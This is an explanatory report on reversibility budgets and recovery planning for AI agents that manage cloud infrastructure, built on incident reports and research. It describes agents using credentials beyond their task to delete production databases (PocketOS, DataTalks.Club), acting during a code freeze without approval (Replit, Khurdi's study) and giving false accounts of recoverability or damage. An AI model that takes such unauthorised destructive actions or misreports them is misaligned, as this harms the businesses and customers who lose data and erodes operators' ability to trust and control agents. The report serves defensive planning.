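# Reversibility budgets and recoverability planning for infrastructure run by AI agents

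## How agents reach infrastructure, and how deleted data comes back

Recoverability planning means deciding in advance how an organisation would get its data and systems back. Companies have long planned for fires, failed disks and mistyped commands, and they now also have to plan for AI agents, which run parts of the infrastructure (the servers, disks, databases and networks) behind their websites and apps. An agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database client or a cloud provider's interface. The same tools that let an agent build and repair systems often let it delete them. One way to limit the damage is a reversibility budget, which caps how much hard-to-undo change agents may make in a given period before a person has to approve more.

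### From an instruction to a deletion

Most companies rent their infrastructure from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They control it through the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed set of operations that programs can request over the internet.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a test copy of an app. The model can act on a server only by writing a tool call, which is text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a shell and a command to run. A program wrapped around the model reads that text and runs the command on the developer's machine, where the command can use any files and saved credentials. The command sends a request to the infrastructure provider's API along with a token, a stored secret that lets a program act on an account within the permissions the token carries. The provider checks the token, performs the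 operation and returns a result. The wrapper passes the result back to the model, which chooses its next call.

An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a customer of the hosting company Railway, and the last step took a single command. Abdelwahab reproduces the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog. The command contains the address of Railway's API, a token that the agent had found on the user's machine, and the operation "volumeDelete" with the identifier of one volume, a virtual disk. Railway's API carried out the request exactly as it would have for a deployment script, a program that puts new versions of an app online with nobody at the keyboard.

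The reason is that Railway's token is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving anything else. The standard's three error codes for rejecting a request cover a malformed request, an invalid or expired token, and a token without permission for the operation. A valid token with wide permissions passes all three checks, whether the request came from an engineer, a script or an agent that had misread its task. Unattended scripts could hardly work if a valid token were not enough.

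In guidance from April 2026, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials allow. Coding assistants that run on a developer's machine use that machine's credentials, and developers often give them administrator roles or even roles in production, the live system that customers use. Companies made those roles broad because they expected a person to think about each command, but an agent with the same role can make thousands of requests in seconds.

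Providers can recognise some agent traffic by the route it takes. AWS operates servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and these servers label every request they pass on so that customers can govern agents' actions separately from people's. A customer could, for instance, write a rule that refuses any deletion carrying the label. Until somebody writes a rule that uses the label, the agent works with the permissions of the user who authorised it. Callers cannot forge the label, because AWS adds it inside its own service, but an agent with a shell can call the API directly and send requests without it. A company that runs its own MCP server must add a tag itself and trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

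### Rows, volumes and accounts

An agent can destroy the same customer records at several levels. A database stores records as rows in tables, and an agent can delete rows by sending the database a command in SQL, the usual database language. The database software checks the command against its own list of users and permissions, without involving the cloud provider. The other tables and the database's log of changes survive. An engineer can often load an older copy alongside the live database and transfer the missing rows.

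The database is stored on a volume, a disk that can be deleted with one request to the provider. The database's permissions don't apply to that request, so a read-only database login offers no protection if a token on the same machine can delete the volume. Deleting the volume removes every table, the log and any backup files saved there. The volume belongs to a project or account that also contains servers and often the backups, so deleting the project or account may remove both the original data and its copies.

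Losing some rows can be as serious as losing a whole database. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on running large services, contrasts sudden loss, such as a million rows being replaced by ten within a minute, with gradual loss, such as ten rows disappearing every minute for several weeks. People soon notice an empty database, but gradual loss can go unnoticed for days or longer, and every new copy of the database made in that time has the same gaps.

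An agent can also delete infrastructure without running a command that mentions deletion. Many companies describe their infrastructure in text files and let a program build it to match. HashiCorp's Terraform is widely used for this. Its "plan" command compares the files with what exists at the provider and lists the changes needed to make them match. "Apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" removes everything that Terraform manages in the current workspace. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, a destroy behaves just like removing every resource from the files and then applying, so an agent that removes a few lines from a file may cause the next "apply" to delete a real database. "Apply" and "destroy" both ask for confirmation first, but an agent with a shell may be able to type the answer, and a setting lets "apply" skip the question.

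Terraform also needs a state file, which records the real object that each configuration entry refers to. An example in HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* links an entry named "foo" to a server with the identifier i-abcd1234. By default, the file is stored in the folder where someone ran Terraform. If Terraform runs on a machine without the file, it has no record of the existing resources and plans to build them all again. If it runs with the wrong state file, "destroy" targets the resources listed in that file.

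### How deleted data comes back

Imagine a web shop that keeps its orders in one database on one volume. Six terms describe what the shop can hope to recover.

A **snapshot** is a copy of a disk, volume or database at one moment, such as the shop's volume at 02:00. A **backup** is a copy kept for loading back into a working system, such as last night's export of the orders, stored in a second account. Google uses this purpose to distinguish backups from archives. An archive might hold seven years of financial records for auditors, and it would be acceptable for retrieval to take a week. A snapshot can serve as a backup, but it is less safe in the same account as the volume, because both can be lost together. Replication keeps several live copies of a database in sync, which helps when a machine fails. It can't replace a backup, because a mistaken deletion spreads to every replica, probably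 before anyone has isolated the problem.

A **soft delete** hides a resource at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which someone can restore it. Gmail's bin, for example, keeps deleted messages for 30 days. The **retention window** is how long a system keeps deleted data or an old copy before destroying it. If the shop keeps each nightly snapshot for 14 days and nobody notices damage for three weeks, no clean copy will be left.

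Undoing a soft delete restores data as it was when it was deleted, while restoring a snapshot returns it as it was when the snapshot was taken. If an agent deletes the shop's volume at 15:00, undoing the soft delete brings back every order up to 15:00, but restoring the 02:00 snapshot loses the last thirteen hours of orders.

The business decides whether thirteen hours is tolerable. The **recovery point objective** is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *RPO* as the point in time to which data must be recovered. A shop that accepts losing one hour of orders cannot rely on nightly snapshots. The **recovery time objective** is the longest time an organisation accepts being without the system during a restore, for example four hours on a weekday. NIST's *RTO* entry ties that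 limit to the moment when the delay begins to hurt the organisation's mission.

The size of the data constrains both. In an example from Google's chapter, exporting a database snapshot takes 40 minutes, so a restore from the latest one may lose up to 40 minutes of work. A full backup of the underlying file system takes hours, and restoring it probably takes just as long. A team can easily meet one objective and miss the other, for example if it makes copies every five minutes but needs two days to load one.

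### Error budgets

The idea of giving risky change a budget comes from site reliability engineering, the practice of having software engineers run live services and automate work that system administrators once did by hand. The practice began at Google in 2003 with a team of seven. The team faced a long-standing conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the people held responsible for outages, who want as little change as possible. Google's *Introduction* to the subject attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system.

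Google's error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before risky changes stop. It equals one minus the availability target, so a service that aims to answer 99.99% of requests may fail 0.01% of them, or 250 on a day with 2.5 million requests. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service that aims to answer 99.999% of queries per quarter has a budget of 0.001%, so a fault that fails 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of it. Product managers set the target, and a monitoring system measures the result. Developers may release new versions while some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop for a time and the effort goes into testing and repair. Failures that no developer caused, such as a network outage, also use up the budget. The scheme depends on somebody having the authority to stop a launch.

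An error budget counts failures after they happen. This works for failed requests, because each one is small and the service resumes afterwards. But a single unrecoverable deletion can exceed any sensible budget for the quarter, and halting further changes does not bring the data back. A budget for hard-to-undo actions therefore has to count each action before it runs.

### Permission to act and ability to undo

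Access controls determine what an agent may do, but not whether anyone can undo its mistakes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) bases its scheme for classifying agents' actions on this distinction. The same delete request, sent with the same token, can be reversed if the storage keeps old versions, but otherwise the data is permanently lost. An agent that may only email customers can still send a message that nobody can take back, while one with full control of a test system may be harmless if engineers can rebuild that system from code in ten minutes.

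People can also answer the second question before the agent starts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither undone nor compensated for. It argues that actions become easier to undo only if someone changes the tools or the workflow, such as by adding an undo operation to an API, making actions reversible by default, or moving irreversible steps to the end. This follows directly from the paper's definitions, but it is still useful in practice. Engineers need to make these changes in advance, because turning on soft delete after a deletion does not restore the data.

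Engineers can also check recovery in advance without forecasting the model's behaviour. It is hard to estimate how often an agent will misread an instruction, and the rate may change with the next model, but an engineer can quickly look up whether a volume has a recent copy in another account that the agent's token can't reach. Permissions are still needed, because restoring a backup can't undo the leak of a customer list, and a shop may still be closed for a day even if the restore succeeds. If the agent's token can also delete the backups or shorten their retention window, the agent can destroy the means of recovery along with the data.

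### What "reversibility budget" means

"Reversibility budget" has no agreed definition, and similar terms in the literature measure different things. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses "reversal budget" for the cost of undoing one action. In its example of a shopping agent, most steps cost 1 and returning a delivered item costs 10. Undoing an addition to the cart costs at most 1, while undoing a shipped order costs at least 12 because the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. The cost of undoing a shipped order has no upper limit, since the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it.

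Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) uses the term in a sense much closer to the one needed for infrastructure. Its budget is a running account of the loss that would remain after all available recovery, kept for each agent, workflow or customer organisation over a set period. Before each action, trusted software outside the agent counts that action's loss against the budget, and it refuses or escalates the action if the budget would be exceeded. Waghmare and Sufi also suggest a pre-approved budget, which the agent could draw on instead of asking first when an action allows only compensation.

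In this report, a reversibility budget limits how much hard-to-undo change agents may make in a given period without new approval. Like an error budget, it is an allowance that stops further change when it runs out. As in Mohammadi's version, each change is deducted from the budget before it is made. The definition here is less strict about units, because the loss that remains after recovery is difficult to value. An organisation that cannot value it may count deleted volumes, rows or gigabytes instead. A company could let its agents permanently delete 50 gigabytes of old log files a day and require an engineer's approval for anything beyond that. It could set the limit for production databases at zero.

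## Reported data losses caused by agents, and what made recovery possible

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of three organisations whose founders then described the loss publicly. All three founders believed for a time that some or all of the data was permanently lost, but they all got it back. None of them recovered it from a backup that they had set up and tested.

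### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X before he knew the outcome.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post, written on Saturday 25 April, says it happened the previous afternoon and names 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also give 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) instead gives 25 April, the day of Crane's post.

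The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent the volumeDelete request, and the volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

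When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such explanations afterwards from the conversation, so they are weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also wrongly described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible.

The token worked because it covered Crane's entire account. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit a token's scope. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

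Crane then found that the backups had disappeared along with the volume. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but he had not known this. The newest copy he could load was three months old. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. PocketOS resumed operating from the old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records from Stripe, a payment company. Customers who had joined PocketOS in the last three months were still paying through Stripe but no longer had an account in the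 database.

According to Leib, the missing data was restored on Sunday 26 April. (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement 27 April, possibly because of time zones.) PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, but Crane said that Cooper had it restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Most of the delay seems to have come from reaching somebody who knew that a usable copy existed and had the authority to load it.

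Abdelwahab writes that customers can schedule their own backups and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. The agent's request had triggered a further deletion that made the backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard. Abdelwahab does not say explicitly which kind the engineers restored, but the passage suggests they used the offsite copies. Crane could not see or restore these himself, and he had no reason to count on them when he wrote his post.

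Railway staff knew before the PocketOS deletion that the API lacked a waiting period. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another customer had lost a production database through the same operation. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume after two were attached at the same location and the database wouldn't start. The customer does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, which Railway queues before emailing the customer a link to restore the volume.

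The employee did not mention disaster backups, and the thread closed automatically without another answer. It is unknown whether Railway could have restored that volume too. Crane's post drew millions of views, and Railway restored his data. It then applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

### DataTalks.Club and AWS, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by its founder Alexey Grigorev (2026), describes how an agent deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and for most of the evening he followed what the agent was doing.

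On Thursday 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second project's website to AWS. He decided to add it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one.

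Without that file, Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had set the agent to run without asking permission, so it was applying the plan while he was still reading it. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first.

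While the agent was removing duplicates through the AWS command line, Grigorev fetched an archive of his old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the nearly empty state file with the production one. The agent then suggested that running "terraform destroy" would be simpler than deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

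The agent worked with the AWS access that Grigorev's own tools had on his laptop, so it didn't need a stray token. He doesn't single out a credential. He also approved the deletion, in that he read the proposal and did not stop it. His approval failed as a safeguard because it depended on a mistaken belief about what was in the state file. His timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's own confirmation.

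At first Grigorev was calm, because AWS made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but he could not open it. AWS support later confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its automated snapshots. Grigorev was an experienced user, but he had not known this could happen.

To open a technical ticket, Grigorev had to buy a higher support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot on AWS's side that did not appear in his account. After a call of up to an hour, the engineers passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly from his Terraform files, which described the infrastructure but did not contain the students' work. AWS made the snapshot visible about 24 hours after the deletion. He loaded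 it and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

If AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, it was about 21 hours old when the deletion happened, and a day's submissions could have been missing. Grigorev writes that all the homework was there. He concluded that AWS keeps backups after a customer deletes them, but one restored snapshot is weak evidence for a general rule. A customer also cannot check the age of a copy they cannot list, or practise restoring it. Grigorev now exports backups to separate file storage that Terraform does not manage, so his next recovery does not have to depend on such a copy.

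Crane held Cursor and Railway responsible for the loss and contacted lawyers, while Grigorev called the loss his own fault and told Rootly that he did not blame the model. Both had wrongly assumed that their backups would survive if the original was deleted. In each case, a single request deleted the original and the backups tied to it.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a platform for creating software by chatting with a model. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July 2025.

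Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any change to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune reports only that the agent ran "unauthorized commands". The agent needed no token from elsewhere because Lemkin had built the whole app, including the database, on Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data. The company then began to separate development and production databases automatically.

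The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, would not work in this case. He appears to have believed it at first. Replit's own quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback as reverting database changes along with the code. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back, so the agent had been wrong. Fortune describes this as a manual recovery by Lemkin, whereas a Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

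Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge an agent's claim that data can't be recovered. An agent that has just deleted a database may have no information about the platform's checkpoints and still answer confidently. If the owner believes it and gives up, starts again or lets the agent attempt a repair, the remaining copy may expire or new data may overwrite it. It is safer to stop the agent and ask the provider whether the data can be restored.

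### A partial recovery and two disputed cases

In July 2026 a developer's agent emptied a database with a command whose name suggests that it only makes a comparison. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase. The developer had also allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems on its own.

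The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure by running saved steps called migrations. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can replay the migrations in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes first. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff" and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma wiped the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.

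The reset affected all 22 tables, including the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. In this case the agent stopped, checked for damage and reported that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database.

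A Swedish television case is less certain, because the broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. English-language coverage repeated the story, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also said that a backup had failed.

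In both versions, the raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again. But whoever deleted the edit, the company lost months of work, and the premiere planned for 22 November moved to 2027. A team that can rebuild something from its inputs should therefore count the labour of rebuilding it as part of the loss.

The dispute over Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, concerns an outage, and neither side has reported lost data. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes in December 2025 and that it chose to delete and recreate a system, which led to 13 hours of disruption. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of AWS's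 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it.

Amazon has not denied that engineers were using an AI tool, but it told Reuters that this was a coincidence. For recovery planning, the two explanations are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive step and succeed only because someone gave it too much access. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about later outages of its online store had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. According to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before staff met to discuss the document. Outsiders cannot tell from these reports how much the agent contributed to the December outage.

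### Where the surviving copies were

The table leaves out the Amazon outage, since it involved no known loss of data.

| Case | What disappeared | Where the surviving copy was | Who could reach it | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production volume and the backups tied to it, which left the owner with a three-month-old copy | Railway's own storage, probably offsite | Railway | About two days |
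| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, automated snapshots, network and servers | Inside AWS, hidden from the customer's account | AWS | About 24 hours |
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Production database | On Replit's platform | The customer or Replit (accounts differ) | Not stated |
| Personal website on Supabase, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables | Backups and other sources | The developer | Not stated; recovery was partial |
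| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (TV4 denies AI involvement) | Finished edit of a season | Raw footage | The production side | Launch moved to 2027 |

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered because their providers held copies that the delete requests had not destroyed. The separation that protected those copies also kept the customers from using them, so both founders had to find the right person at the provider, and one had to buy a support contract first. To get the same protection without the wait, a company can keep a copy in a second account, under credentials that the agent does not have, and write down who may restore from it.

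A provider's hidden copy may also not help if the deletion happens at a different level. In May 2026 another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asking for the treatment PocketOS had received. A command inside the customer's database had removed a schema (a named group of tables) containing an active business's bookings and financial records. The dashboard showed no backups. In the post, docrocket-mad did not say who or what ran the command.

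According to the answer pinned to the thread, the two cases differed. PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway treats as damage to infrastructure. In this case the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, so Railway's safeguards did not apply and it could not reverse an individual query. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to extract the lost records from the database's log of changes. The customer said Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably implied wider protection than Railway provides.

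### The study of 290 public reports

These cases reached the press or came from people with an audience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects a broader set of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files on users' machines. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where people report software faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

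They then separated harm that had happened from harm that could happen:

- 158 incidents, in which the report confirmed actual harm
- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack
- 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect

The researchers read 100 reports to define their labels for causes and effects. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest, refining the definitions as they went.

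The harm figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding any report that was unclear on the point being measured. Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, for example when an agent replaced a source file with a stub or filled it with invented data. Deletion made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. A company that guards only against delete commands would therefore miss the largest group. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so a bin for deleted files won't contain the earlier version.

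In 42% of reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on to system files, the user's other files or secrets. Some agents misunderstood the goal and deleted files the user had asked them to rename. Others understood the task but misused the tool. One tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's entire home folder, because the shell reads an unprotected "~" as the address of that folder. The model's errors contributed to the harm in 168 of the 290 reports. Failures in the software around the model, including its guardrails, contributed in 218, and many reports involved both.

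Zhong and colleagues sorted the outcomes by how hard recovery was, where the report made this clear:

| Outcome | Share of reports with a known outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% | Returning to a version saved in git, a tool that keeps a project's history |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | Restoring from backups |
| Unrecoverable | 40% | 23% total loss, such as personal data with no backup; 17% partial loss, such as work not yet saved in git |

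In many of these examples, recovery seems to have depended on preparation. After a mistaken deletion, a user who committed the file to git that morning can restore it in a moment, while one who last committed it a week ago may lose a week's work. Leaks are an exception because they can't be undone, so the owner of a leaked password can only replace it.

Most users noticed the damage at once (83%), but 10% found out later, and in 8% of the reports the affected user never did. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% made false statements about it, such as inventing recovery steps. The agent in the Supabase case, which stopped and reported the damage, behaved unusually well compared with the agents in these reports. An organisation can't rely on the agent to report damage, so it needs another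 way to detect it, such as an alert when a table suddenly shrinks.

### The limits of incident evidence

Grigorev's well-described loss is enough to show that one command can delete a database along with its snapshots, and operators can act on that without a larger sample. Reported cases are not a reliable measure of how often such losses happen, because the people who experience them choose whether to report them.

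People have little reason to report an agent's mistake that they undid in ten seconds, so permanent losses can be overrepresented in public reports. In an invented example, agents cause 900 recoverable losses and 100 permanent ones, and users report 2% of the recoverable losses and 12% of the permanent ones. The public record would then contain 18 recoverable losses and 12 permanent ones, so permanent losses would make up 40% of the reports but only 10% of the events. Nobody knows the real reporting rates. There is also a bias in the other direction, because losses that go unnoticed are never reported.

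Press coverage is also selective. The headline of *'I broke something'*, a TechRadar story by Fadilpašić (2026), describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also includes the agent's admission. Apologies appeared in only about a fifth of the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, but they make good headlines, so a reader who knows the subject from the news could easily come to expect an agent to admit its mistakes.

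A report also reflects only what its author knew when writing it. Anyone classifying Crane's post when it appeared would have recorded three months of lost data, which would have been wrong a day or so later. Some of the 40% may likewise have ended better than the original reports suggest. People giving first-hand accounts may also have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway and Amazon were defending services they sell. Where opposing parties agree, as Crane and Railway do on the command and the reach of the token, the facts are fairly reliable.

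The larger gap is that nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. The 158 confirmed incidents would be far more alarming if they came from 10,000 sessions than if they came from a billion. Without that number, the study can't show how likely an agent is to destroy something on a given day or how products rank. It includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but the difference may reflect how many people use each tool, how long they let it run and where they post complaints.

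The recovery figures also do not transfer directly to cloud infrastructure. The study concerns files on people's own machines, where there may be no second copy. A cloud provider may hold copies the customer does not know about, but a single request to it can also remove far more than one person's files. An organisation that wants its own figure could count its agents' runs, record every destructive action (including those reversed within a minute), and note how long each recovery took.

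The same gap affects comparisons with people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but it would show that agents are as safe as engineers only if somebody had measured both on similar work with similar access. The incident reports do not show that agents are less safe, either. People also delete the wrong volume, as antjanlaban's post appears to show, and Railway's API handled that request the same way as an agent's.

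## Classifying resources and actions by how far they can be undone

Crane and Grigorev did not learn what their providers could restore until an agent had deleted everything. A company can find out most of this beforehand by listing what the agent's credentials can reach and labeling each action by how far somebody could undo its result. The label helps the company decide whether the agent may act alone.

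An invented booking service will serve as the example. It lets small guesthouses take reservations online, and its operations agent deploys new versions, repairs faults and removes unused resources. The agent's credentials reach six things:

- a 360 GB customer database with accounts and reservations
- a document bucket (cloud storage for files) with contracts and scanned identity papers
- the Terraform state file, which links the company's configuration to its real servers
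- the DNS records, which tell browsers which server answers to the company's web address
- an encryption key, without which nobody can read the documents in the bucket
- an email service that can write to every customer

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five reversibility classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples in the last column come from the booking service.

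| Class | Criterion | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Counting today's reservations |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note with a saved old version |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the owner accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Deleting a spare web server that Terraform can replace |
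| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time | Changing the main DNS record |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys data for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone | Emailing every customer |

The classes describe calls that work as requested, so they don't cover bugs in the tool. If a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo sets the class, and an unfamiliar call counts as R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action, and someone at the booking service will have to do so before the agent sends each newsletter.

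R1, unlike R2, requires the earlier state to return exactly. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a newly created table left a small internal table behind, so the database was equivalent to the original but not identical. R2 also requires someone to have agreed on what difference and cost are acceptable. The existence of a refund function doesn't show that a refund repairs everything.

The software published with the scheme is less permissive than the table. By default, it refers R2, R3 and R4 calls to a person. For R0 and R1 calls, the agent application's own rules still apply, so an R1 label alone doesn't allow a call.

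### What exact restoration requires

An action belongs in R1 only if three conditions hold:

- There is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an agent mistakenly changes the price of a room from €90 to €900, it can restore the old price from the audit log, provided it has permission to edit prices. But if a guest saw €900 on the website and booked elsewhere, restoring the price does not recover that booking. Most writes to a customer-facing database become visible within seconds, so R1 mainly covers internal files, test systems and drafts.

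The PocketOS deletion did not meet the authority condition, since only Railway could load the surviving copy. The deletion was therefore R3 at best, and Crane, who did not know about the copy, would have been right to class it as R4. It is safer to base a class only on copies that somebody in the company can find and list.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

The right label for an action can depend on the interface and arguments used. Railway customers could once reverse a volume deletion made in the dashboard but not one made through the API, so a single label for "delete volume" would have been wrong. The Prisma command that emptied a developer's database was destructive only because of the address the agent gave it.

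Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for calls with particular arguments. They advise that each rule describe a safe form of the call narrowly. Checking that a dangerous word is missing is not enough. Nor is checking that a database query begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, because such a query can still call a function that changes data.

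The class also depends on who is acting. If the bucket keeps old versions of files but only engineers may restore them, overwriting a contract is R1 for an engineer and R3 for the agent.

The action "close tab" has no fixed class, because how much can be recovered depends on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. A draft in a plain text box came back complete in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich text editor came back in none of the three browsers, while a page that saved every change locally returned the full text in all of them. They tried two drafts per combination and operated Safari differently from the others, so the results are enough to show that the class varies but are weak evidence about browsers in general.

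An action can also break a rule even when its tool is labeled reversible. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on simulated company systems. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board to approve a change. Models from all six families tested went ahead without approval in at least one run, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. The tool they used was correctly labeled "reversible", since a further call could reset the field. Khurdi nevertheless counts the damage as irreversible because resetting the field does not supply the missing approval. "Irreversible" is a strong word here, since the board could still review the change late, but a gate relying on the label alone would have treated the call as a routine edit.

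A usable label therefore includes the action, the resource, the relevant settings and the identity performing the action. One entry for the booking service might read "operations agent overwrites a document, with old versions kept for 30 days and the agent allowed to restore them".

### Saving a copy first

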